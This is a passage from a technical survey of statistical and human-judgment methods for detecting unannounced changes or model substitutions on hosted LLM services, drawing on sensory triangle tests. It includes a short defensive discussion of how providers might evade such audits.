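2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are the embeddings of two old responses, Y and Y′ are those of two new ones, and the bars stand for distance. It has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The formula works for single numbers too. For the response lengths in the earlier example, an old and a new response differ by 46.25 words on average, two old ones by 38.3 and two new ones by 21.7, which gives an energy distance of 32.5.

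*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance in a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, the system sends a hosted model 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It adds up the energy distances across prompts and calculates a p-value by shuffling labels within each prompt. It then combines the p-values over time and reports a change when the evidence passes a threshold.

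Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor by altering models on their own server. The system detected a switch to another model family, a new model version, new serving software and 8-bit compression at the next check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the trials were short and used small models. The system also monitored commercial hosts of the model Kimi K2. In November 2025, it found no changes in the developer's own service but reported a change at nearly every check of another provider. When it reported a change at a third provider in December, that company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

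Stability Monitor keeps costs low by using only the first token of each response. Most changes to a model's weights shift the probabilities of that token on some prompt, so this works well for detecting whether anything has changed. But it could miss a new system prompt that only shortened the ends of long answers, because the first tokens might not change.

Embeddings of whole responses cover the later text but tend to lose details of wording. In the system-prompt experiment by Wang and colleagues, an MMD test on such embeddings reported a change in 20% of cases, while Model Equality Testing reported one in 67%. Missing small differences in phrasing is useful for someone who wants to ignore them, but a problem for someone whose software depends on exact wording.

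Nearest-neighbour tests, one of the families of methods that *ASK-NN* (2026) builds on, also use distances. The tester pools all the responses and checks whether each one's nearest neighbour tends to come from the same version. *ASK-NN* points out that adjacent tokens in a text depend strongly on one another, which breaks the usual assumption of independent data. Treating a 500-token response as 500 observations would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

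### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

The methods so far need someone to choose the features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, let a classifier learn them from the data. The tester labels each response with its version, trains the classifier on some of the responses, and measures how often it predicts the correct label for the rest. If the versions are the same, its accuracy should be near 50%.

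With n held-out responses, half from each version, chance alone gives an accuracy with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 200 responses, the classifier must reach about 56% for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If its true accuracy is 55%, the power is 41% with 200 held-out responses and 94% with 1,000, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. These figures assume independent responses. With several responses per prompt, shuffling the held-out labels within each prompt is a safer way to find the p-value.

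Responses used to train a classifier can't also be used for the test. A more flexible classifier can learn subtler patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer responses for testing. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than tests designed for comparing groups. One reason is that accuracy counts a confident correct prediction the same as a lucky guess. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, proved that, for a difference between the means of two bell-shaped distributions, a test based on a simple classifier's accuracy improves with more data at the best possible rate. The two results are compatible because such a test can still need, say, twice as much data as a rival.

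Classifiers have distinguished some pairs of language models accurately and others no better than chance. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training responses from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, and none of the 32 results was significant. Cai and colleagues report that the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in distinguishing unrelated models and about 80% in distinguishing larger and smaller models of one family.

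Yet the Hamming test detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 70B in practically every trial, with only 250 responses from each version. The prompts and temperatures were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but the Hamming test probably did better because compression affects different prompts in different ways. For example, compression might make a model more likely to begin with "The" on one prompt and less likely on another. A test that compares responses prompt by prompt can detect both shifts, but a classifier that has to work on new prompts needs a difference that holds across prompts, which is missing here. The same problem affects any feature test that pools the responses to all prompts.

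When a classifier succeeds, its result is easier to interpret than an MMD. An accuracy of 70% means that the classifier identified the correct version for 70% of the responses. The tester can also read the responses it classified with the highest confidence to see what distinguishes the two versions.

### Testing tool choices

The one-hot kernel becomes practical again when a model chooses between a few tools, because identical choices are common. AgentProv, the tool test designed by Wang and colleagues, uses it in each of 20 scenarios. The MMD depends only on the squared differences between the two versions' shares of each choice. If the old version picks one of two calendar tools 50% of the time and the new version picks it 70% of the time, that scenario contributes 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, before averaging across scenarios. The tester can also see which scenarios contributed most to a positive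 result.

Repeating requests is more useful here than it is for estimating an average score. With 20 scenarios and 10 requests for each, AgentProv distinguished 94% of the 630 pairs of models. With 60 scenarios and 5 requests for each, it distinguished only 69%, even though it used 300 requests per model instead of 200. Five requests per scenario are too few to estimate how often a model picks each tool.

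In the system-prompt experiment, Model Equality Testing reported a change in three of five models even when the message was a single space, while AgentProv reported none. On nine hosted models, Model Equality Testing reported a difference from the reference in eight and AgentProv in two. For five of the nine, the provider's reported token count suggested a hidden system prompt, which may account for some of the disagreement, but nobody outside the providers knows what they were running.

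AgentProv records only which tool the model calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when agents repeated the same task, the sequence of tools was more consistent (0.87, where 1 means identical) than the details they filled in, such as search queries and date formats (0.69). A change in those details would not affect AgentProv's result.

### How the features limit what a test can find

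The table takes five imaginary changes and shows which of four tests could detect them, given enough responses.

| Change in the new version | Hamming kernel, first 50 tokens | Word count | First-token embedding | Name of the tool called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers no longer end with a safety warning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Every answer begins with "Sure," | Yes | Yes, but only slightly longer | Yes | No |
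| Synonyms replace some words early in the answer, but not the first | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model prefers a different calendar | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model uses the right calendar but the wrong date | No | No | No | No |

A tester who does not know what to expect can run several tests, but each one adds another chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005.

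Fisher's method combines the p-values instead, by adding up their logarithms. Three tests with a p-value of 0.10 each, none of them significant alone, give a combined p-value of about 0.03. This is valid only if the tests are independent, and tests on different features of the same texts often are not. A tester can avoid the problem by combining the features into one score and running a permutation test on that score, because shuffling whole responses preserves the correlations between their features.

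Dima and colleagues lost little sensitivity by correcting for many tests. With 22,000 texts in each mixture, testing all their features together under the Bonferroni correction detected every 3-point difference, as did testing word count alone. The combined test missed the 2-point differences that word count alone usually caught, but it didn't require anyone to guess in advance that word count was the feature to test.

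## Cheap tests for repeated monitoring of a hosted model

A provider can change a hosted model without announcing it, so a customer who wants to detect changes has to keep testing. The main obstacle is then cost. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench, a public project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and lasted only 40 days. Stability Monitor is cheaper but still needs 800 short responses for each check. The tests in this section need between 10 and 250.

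### Reading the probabilities of one token

Some providers return each token with the log probabilities of the most probable candidates for that position, usually the top 5 to 20. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0 means certainty and −0.7 means about 50%.

Log probabilities hold far more information than the sampled token itself. Suppose a change lowers a token's probability from 61% to 50%. Detecting this with 80% power takes more than 300 responses from each version if the tester sees only the sampled tokens, but a handful of requests is enough if the tester sees the log probabilities. Log probabilities fluctuate a little between requests even when the model has not changed, so checking for an exact match would not work.

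Log probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues tried with the prompt "x", deals with the fluctuation in five steps.

1. Send "x" to each version several times (ten in the main experiments), and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. List every token that appears in any of the replies. If a reply leaves out a token on the list, fill in the lowest log probability in that reply, because the true value cannot be higher.
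3. For each token, average the log probabilities across the old version's replies and across the new version's.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. With n tokens and averages aᵢ and bᵢ, the test statistic is S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.
5. Turn S into a p-value with a permutation test that shuffles the replies between the two versions.

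Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| First token | Old average | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.5 (61%) | −0.7 (50%) | 0.2 |
| Hi | −1.2 (30%) | −1.1 (33%) | 0.1 |
| It | −3.0 (5.0%) | −3.3 (3.7%) | 0.3 |

S is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The rare token contributes the most, although its probability fell by little more than one percentage point. Few users would see that token, but its log probability is as easy to read as any other token's.

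The main drawback is that most providers do not supply log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every model on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. They counted each model served by each provider as a separate endpoint. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from barely changed to ruined. Some copies get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, with one conversation per step. Others get the same training through LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The rest have some weights set to zero ("pruning") or random noise added to every weight. The training conversations came from real users of GPT-4, because the researchers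 wanted changes that resemble the ones providers make.

They applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and compared three tests: log probability tracking, Model Equality Testing with the Hamming kernel, and a comparison of accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In the results, the AUC is the probability that the test statistic is larger when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself.

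| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Getting ten fresh replies every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still only about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking.

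The intervals for the top two tests, log probability tracking and the algebra questions, overlap, so the overall AUC does not show that log probability tracking is much more sensitive. The averages include large changes that any test would catch, and the gap is clearer for small changes. With an AUC of 0.9 as the threshold for detection, Model Equality Testing could detect pruning only when it removed half the weights. The algebra test could detect the removal of 1 weight in 16, and log probability tracking 1 in 1,024. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary training.

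All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, probably because LoRA changes a model far less than ordinary training does in the same number of steps. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then looked for a test nearly as sensitive that didn't need log probabilities. They call their method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens tie for the most probable first token.

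Ties are useful because of how temperature affects token probabilities. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens matter and a tiny update raises the first token's score by 0.01. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the update for two prompts, one where the two scores were equal before the update and one where the first token's score was already 1 higher.

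| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting the update with either prompt would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At 0.001, the update shifts the tied prompt's output from an even split to almost always the same token, so a few requests are enough. The other prompt gives the same token before and after the update, so it is useless at this temperature.

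The paper's main theorem makes this general. It measures how easy a small change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the shift in the token probabilities and the noise is the randomness of the draw. For two tokens, the squared ratio reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) δ² / T²,

where p is the first token's probability before the change and δ is how far the change moves one score relative to the other. On a tied prompt, p stays at 1/2, so the squared ratio is δ²/(4T²). It quadruples each time the temperature halves, and it has no upper limit. On any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. That outweighs the growth of 1/T², and the ratio goes to zero. The one exception for tied prompts is a change that moves the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost no change to the weights would do.

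Exact ties between scores are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen because scores can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding, which can make two close scores equal, and to small fluctuations on busy servers, which change which of two nearly tied scores is higher from one request to the next.

### Finding and using border inputs

Those fluctuations also make border inputs easy to find without access to the model's internals. The tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt that gives more than one answer. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three responses agree with probability 1/4, so the tester keeps it with probability 3/4. Three requests per prompt is the cheapest choice if fewer than three-quarters of the candidates are border inputs.

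The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per input, or 15 in all. Three answers are too few for the simplest rule, which reports a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. That rule would wrongly flag an unchanged model a quarter of the time on each input.

The experiments instead used a graded measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets. Chauvin and colleagues averaged it over the five prompts. If every prompt goes from an even split to a single token, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gave three identical answers by chance, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

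In a new run of TinyChange with nine models and a wider range of changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Log probability tracking still did better. The researchers also tuned the rival methods this time, and Model Equality Testing improved greatly at temperature zero, reaching 0.88 at $67 a year. Its score of 0.670 in the first study therefore reflects the settings as much as the method. At B3IT's budget, though, it scored only 0.61.

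Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. When they doubled the number of prompts and paid for extra reasoning tokens where necessary, they found at least one on 78% and the five that the standard set-up needs on 69%. The trial covered only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models. On two endpoints, the model's reasoning was hidden, so they could not observe the true first token.

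Results for the same model can differ between hosting services. In an earlier search, the researchers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none in nearly 15,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock.

The method is sensitive because even a small change to the model breaks the tie. For the same reason, a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. A tester may therefore have to search for new border inputs after every detected change. Leshin and colleagues give this as a reason for using the same prompts for every model in Stability Monitor, which only needs new baseline responses after a change.

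### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Log probability tracking and B3IT normally compare a service's outputs with its earlier outputs, so they will not detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the start. To check for that, an auditor needs responses from a source known to be genuine.

The rank-based uniformity test uses a copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. In the experiments in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 responses to each prompt with the local copy. For every response, the local copy ranks each token among the possible tokens at that position, with 1 for the most probable. The response's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a response with many improbable tokens gets a high score.

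For each prompt, the auditor calculates the fraction r of local responses that score below the service's response, breaking ties at random. The Cramér–von Mises test sorts the values from all n prompts and measures how far they are from the even spacing expected of identical models:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² gives a small p-value.

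The researchers averaged the test's power over every share of requests that might go to the substitute, from 0% to 100%, because a dishonest provider might use it for only some requests. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models with 4-bit weights, higher than Model Equality Testing's in each case. With 8-bit weights, it was 0.05 for two of the models, which is no higher than the test's false positive rate. Hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with average power of at least 0.85.

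The rank-based test uses how probable the words are, so trivial differences in formatting affect it less. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each response from a Mistral model. This caused Model Equality Testing to report a difference in 100% of trials, while the rank-based test reported one in 19%. When the researchers put the space back, the figure for Model Equality Testing fell to 21%.

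Its main limitation is that it needs a local copy of the model, so it only works for models with published weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's own service as the trusted source. The test is for customers of relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. It asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models asked to pick at random strongly favour certain options, and these differ from model to model. A test with five such questions and 250 requests to the relay cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced in the paper.

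The test had high detection rates across all 240 pairings of 16 models. As in the AgentProv trial, these were separate models rather than small updates of one model. Configuration changes could also trigger the test when the model was the same, and Miao and colleagues note that the cause cannot be identified from responses alone.

### How a provider could evade an audit

Cai and colleagues describe several ways for a dishonest provider to hide a substitution. The simplest is to use the cheap substitute for only some requests. If the substitute produces a share q of the responses, the difference between the two output distributions shrinks to q times its full size. The MMD, the measure used in Model Equality Testing, is a squared distance, so it shrinks to q² times its full size, or 4% when the share is 20%. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the responses from two large Llama models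 with responses from 8-bit copies, the test detected the difference no more often than chance.

A provider could also learn to recognise audit prompts and send those to the genuine model. A customer who sends "x" every hour or the same benchmark questions every week is easy to spot. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts and never repeats one, although its designers have not tried it against a provider who knows how it works. Chauvin and colleagues point out that treating test prompts differently could cause inconsistencies that someone else might notice, and that being discovered would damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

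It is even easier for a provider to withhold information. It can prevent log probability tracking by no longer returning log probabilities, or raise the cost of tracking by requiring longer responses. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. It still allowed single-token outputs on its own service, so there is no reason to think it was trying to stop auditors.

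Cai and colleagues see trusted hardware as the strongest defence. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and give the customer cryptographic proof of which software and weights are inside. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. However, the provider has to agree to offer this proof.

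### What monitoring found on live services

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" once an hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. With so many comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would have produced many false alarms, so they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

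An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule therefore made the method much less sensitive, and it probably missed many small changes. It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate for Fireworks AI was 2.2. The rule flagged nothing for OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring.

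All but three of the changes affected models with published weights. Each host chooses its own software, compression and hardware, so these models can behave differently even though their weights are fixed and anyone can download them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the earlier cases. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

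In B3IT's smaller live trial, Chauvin, Lalanne and their co-workers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. One has a documented cause. In January 2026 the provider Together AI announced that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer model twice the size.

These tests show that something changed, but not what changed or by how much. The size of S measures only a shift in the first token after a meaningless prompt, not a change in anything a user cares about. One alarm at the provider Chutes came from a model whose probabilities had stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. A single training step on one harmless conversation can also trigger the test.

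The cheap test can also miss a serious change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a provider making its model stop earlier at busy times. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare and suggest using it to decide when to run a more thorough test.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, even though the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what went wrong and why the company took weeks to find out.

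The first fault began on August 5, when the system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual.

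The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on one type of chip on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Anthropic had rewritten the code that chooses the next token, which exposed the bug, a shortcut that sometimes discarded the most probable token. This depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

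None of Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations or trial releases to small groups of users revealed the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer can still be correct. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The complaints were confusing because three faults were causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

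The cheap tests would probably have performed poorly too. Log probability tracking was impossible because Anthropic did not provide log probabilities. Misrouting affects a test in the same way as deliberate mixing, and the misrouted share was only 0.8%. A customer who sent one request an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once on a given day in early August. The stray Thai words could appear anywhere in a response, so a test of first tokens would have missed most of them.

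Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that distinguish working from broken set-ups more reliably, and it planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Unlike an outside tester, a company that runs the servers can send the same prompts to each group of servers separately, so a fault affecting 0.8% of all traffic shows up in every response from the group that has it.

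## Blinded comparisons by human judges

A statistical test can detect a change that no reader would notice, so a tester who cares about what readers notice needs human judges. Food companies use sensory difference tests to find out whether customers will taste a change in a recipe. In these tests, judges compare samples without knowing which is which. The same designs work for text, but they need adapting because one model's responses vary much more than samples from one batch of food.

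### Five standard designs

| Design | What the judge receives | What the judge does | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Three samples, two from one version and one from the other | Picks the odd one out | 1/3 |
| Duo–trio | A reference sample, then one sample from each version | Says which of the two matches the reference | 1/2 |
| Tetrad | Four samples, two from each version | Sorts them into two pairs | 1/3 |
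| Same–different | Two samples, from one version or from both | Says "same" or "different" | No fixed rate |
| Degree of difference | Two samples, from one version or from both | Rates how different they are | No fixed rate |

None of these designs requires the tester to specify what kind of difference to look for. If the tester can specify it, for example by asking judges which response is friendlier, other designs need far fewer trials.

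The triangle, duo–trio and tetrad tests are forced-choice designs, so judges must answer even when they are guessing. This matters because judges disagree about how different two things must be to count as different. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, compare this standard to a yardstick whose length varies between judges and over time. In a same–different test, a judge with a long yardstick may perceive a difference and still answer "same". In a triangle test the yardstick has no effect, because the judge must pick one of the three samples as the odd one out.

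The same–different test therefore needs pairs from a single version as well as mixed pairs. If a judge calls 60% of the mixed pairs different, the tester can conclude little without knowing how often the same judge calls single-version pairs different.

Testers also have to control the order of the samples. With versions A and B, a triangle test has six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB), and each should come up equally often. Food scientists label samples with random three-digit codes, since labels such as "1" and "2" might suggest a ranking.

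### What d′ measures

The percentage of correct answers depends on the test's design, so it is a poor measure of how noticeable a difference is. Researches instead use d′ (d-prime), which comes from signal detection theory. A judge's impression of the same sample varies, so the theory treats each impression as a random draw from a bell curve. The two products have curves with different centres, and d′ is the distance between those centres divided by the curves' standard deviation.

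A d′ of 0 means that judges cannot tell the products apart. At a d′ of 1, a judge who has to say which of two samples has more of a named quality, such as sweetness, is right 76% of the time. This rises to 92% at a d′ of 2 and 98% at a d′ of 3.

In a triangle test, the model assumes that the judge picks the sample whose impression is farthest from the other two. The judge is right if the odd sample's impression is far enough from the midpoint of the matching pair, namely more than 1.5 times the gap between the members of that pair. The probability of this is given by Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, as

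P = 2 ∫₀^∞ [Φ(−z√3 + d′√(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d′√(2/3))] φ(z) dz.

Here z is the gap between the matching samples in standardised units, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under that curve to the left of a given point. The two Φ terms are the chances that the odd sample lands far enough away, on one side or the other, to be picked out. When d′ is 0, the formula gives 1/3, the success rate from guessing.

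A d′ of about 1 corresponds to 42 correct answers in 100 triangle tests, 49 in 100 tetrads and 58 in 100 duo–trio tests (Bi and Kuesten, 2024, *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*). The triangle result is 9 points above chance and the tetrad result is 16 points above, so a tester who wants 80% power at this d′ needs about 200 triangle tests but only about 60 tetrads. Even though each tetrad has an extra sample, the judges would read about 240 responses in all instead of 600.

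The tetrad test's fourth sample can make the task harder. In *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, it reduced the measured size of the difference, but the tetrad was still more powerful than the triangle test. Readers depend less on memory than tasters do because they can reread, but four long responses are a lot to compare.

The triangle formula also assumes that samples differ along one dimension, but texts can differ in tone, length, accuracy and many other ways at once. An established version of the model behind the formula covers several dimensions, but its probabilities have no simple formula. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides fast ways to calculate them. Variation in dimensions unaffected by the change makes the odd sample harder to find. For text,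 a d′ from the one-dimensional formula is therefore best treated as a summary of how well judges did, and it may understate how much the versions differ in the respect that changed.

### A triangle test worked through

A real test on vegetables shows the calculation. Loustau, Lefer and Ducos (2022), in *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices*, gave 43 untrained people three samples of zucchini each, some organic and some conventional, and 23 picked the odd one out. Guessing would produce about 14 correct answers on average. The p-value is the probability of getting 23 or more by guessing:

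p = Σ C(43, i) (1/3)ⁱ (2/3)⁴³⁻ⁱ, for i from 23 to 43,

where C(43, i) is the number of ways to choose which i people are right. The sum is 0.005, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. In a test of this size, 20 correct answers would have been just enough for a p-value below 0.05.

The share of correct answers is 23/43, or 53.5%. Setting P to 0.535 in the triangle formula and solving for d′ gives about 1.65. The estimate is rough because so few people took part, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.4. The test is good evidence that people could taste a difference, but that difference could have been anywhere from faint to fairly obvious.

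Loustau and colleagues also estimate how many people actually noticed a difference. If 13 noticed and the other 30 guessed, about 10 of the guessers would be right, for a total of 23 correct answers. This estimate is easy to explain to a manager, but Christensen warns that dividing people into those who always notice and those who always guess is almost never realistic. Most people notice a faint difference some of the time.

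To plan the size of a test, the tester chooses the smallest d′ worth detecting. In Christensen's example, detecting a d′ of 0.9 with 80% power takes 297 triangle tests. Running 300 would give only 77% power, because the number of correct answers needed for significance is a whole number, and power drops slightly when that number goes up by one.

### When responses from one version also differ

In a triangle test of food, the two matching samples usually come from the same batch and are nearly identical. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that the test cannot separate the effect of the change under study from unevenness within the products. Such unevenness is normal for language models, because at normal temperature two responses from the same version are different texts.

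The matching responses have to be separate samples from the same version. If the same text were used twice, a judge could answer correctly every time just by spotting which two texts were identical, even if the third differed only by a comma.

Variation between responses adds to the judge's own noise and so lowers d′. If the responses vary with three times the variance of the judge's noise, the total variance is four times that of the judge's noise alone, so the standard deviation doubles and d′ halves. A d′ of 0.9 would fall to 0.45, and the number of triangle tests needed for 80% power would rise from 297 to about 4,100.

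Rare features cause even more trouble. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini versions, 0.7% of the stable version's responses contained a table, compared with 13.9% of the preview's. A judge who noticed every table, and guessed when tables didn't help, would be correct 42% of the time on triangles with two stable responses and one preview response, because a single table usually comes from the preview response. On triangles with two preview responses and one stable response, a single table usually comes from one of the matching pair, and the judge would wrongly pick that response. The judge would be correct on only 27% of these triangles, which is worse than guessing.

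Averaged over both kinds of triangle test, the judge is right 34.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 10,000 tests, even though the preview used tables 20 times as often.

The most direct remedy is to give judges several responses from each version. If each sample in the triangle is a bundle of 20 responses, about 95% of the preview's bundles contain at least one table, compared with 13% of the stable version's. A judge who checks only whether a bundle contains a table would then be right 78% of the time. But each triangle would contain 60 responses, which judges can skim for layout but few would read closely enough to notice a change in reasoning.

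Another option is the degree-of-difference test, which sensory scientists introduced for products that vary from batch to batch. Judges rate how different two samples seem, and the ratings for pairs of the same product serve as the baseline for pairs of different products. Bi and Kuesten give an example with 250 pairs of each kind, rated from 1 to 6, where 6 is the most different.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
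|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the same product | 66 | 29 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 15 |
| Pairs of different products | 21 | 10 | 46 | 68 | 37 | 68 |

Judges gave a rating of 4 or more to 69% of the mixed pairs and 29% of the same-product pairs, so an analyst who looked only at the mixed pairs would have exaggerated the difference. The estimated d′ is about 2.

For language models, the same-product pairs become pairs of responses from the same version, and the test needs these control pairs for both versions. The tester can use the average rating for each kind of pair in the energy distance formula, in place of the distances between embeddings. If each response appears in only one pair, the tester can get a p-value by shuffling the pair labels (old-old, new-new and old-new) within each prompt.

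This design works well despite general variability, but judges still learn little about a rare feature from single responses. In the Gemini example, only one of the two responses would have a table in 14.4% of mixed pairs and 12.7% of same-version pairs, so judges would need bundles of responses here too.

A tester can also settle for detecting only larger differences. *Raw and Cooked Quality of Gilthead Seabream Fillets* used a tetrad test designed to detect a fairly large d′ of 1.2, because fish fillets vary a lot within a batch. The test needed at least 32 people.

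In any design, different judges should see different responses. If 43 people all judge the same three responses and one is a poem, nearly everyone will pick the poem. Even if the two versions are identical, there is a one-in-three chance that the poem is the response labelled as the odd one, and the binomial test will then show overwhelming evidence of a change. Using fresh responses for each judge averages out such accidents. If that is too expensive, the tester should treat each set of three responses as one observation, however many people judge it.

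### Why a preference vote is not a difference test

In most public comparisons of chatbots, people choose the response they prefer. Their votes measure preference and can miss a difference in behavior. Suppose a new version uses many more emojis and everyone notices, but half the judges like the change and half don't. The vote will be close to 50–50, as it would be if the two versions were identical.

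In the zucchini test, for example, Loustau and colleagues also asked people which sample they preferred. The 23 who had picked the odd one out were split almost evenly between organic and conventional (p = 0.5).

*Microwave Roasting as an Alternative to Convection Roasting* (Schouteten, Lemarcq and colleagues, 2023) compared dark chocolate made from beans roasted in two ways. A trained panel did 51 triangle tests over three sessions and could tell the chocolates apart, with a d′ of 1.62. A group of 130 ordinary consumers showed no significant preference. The consumers had less training than the panel, so some of them may not have tasted a difference. The preference question cannot separate them from consumers who tasted a difference but had no preference.

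When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators write prompts on personal subjects, such as dating or venting about a bad day, and compare the two models' responses in 850 conversations. The evaluators saw the models only as "Model A" and "Model B", labels that Surge AI assigned at random for each conversation.

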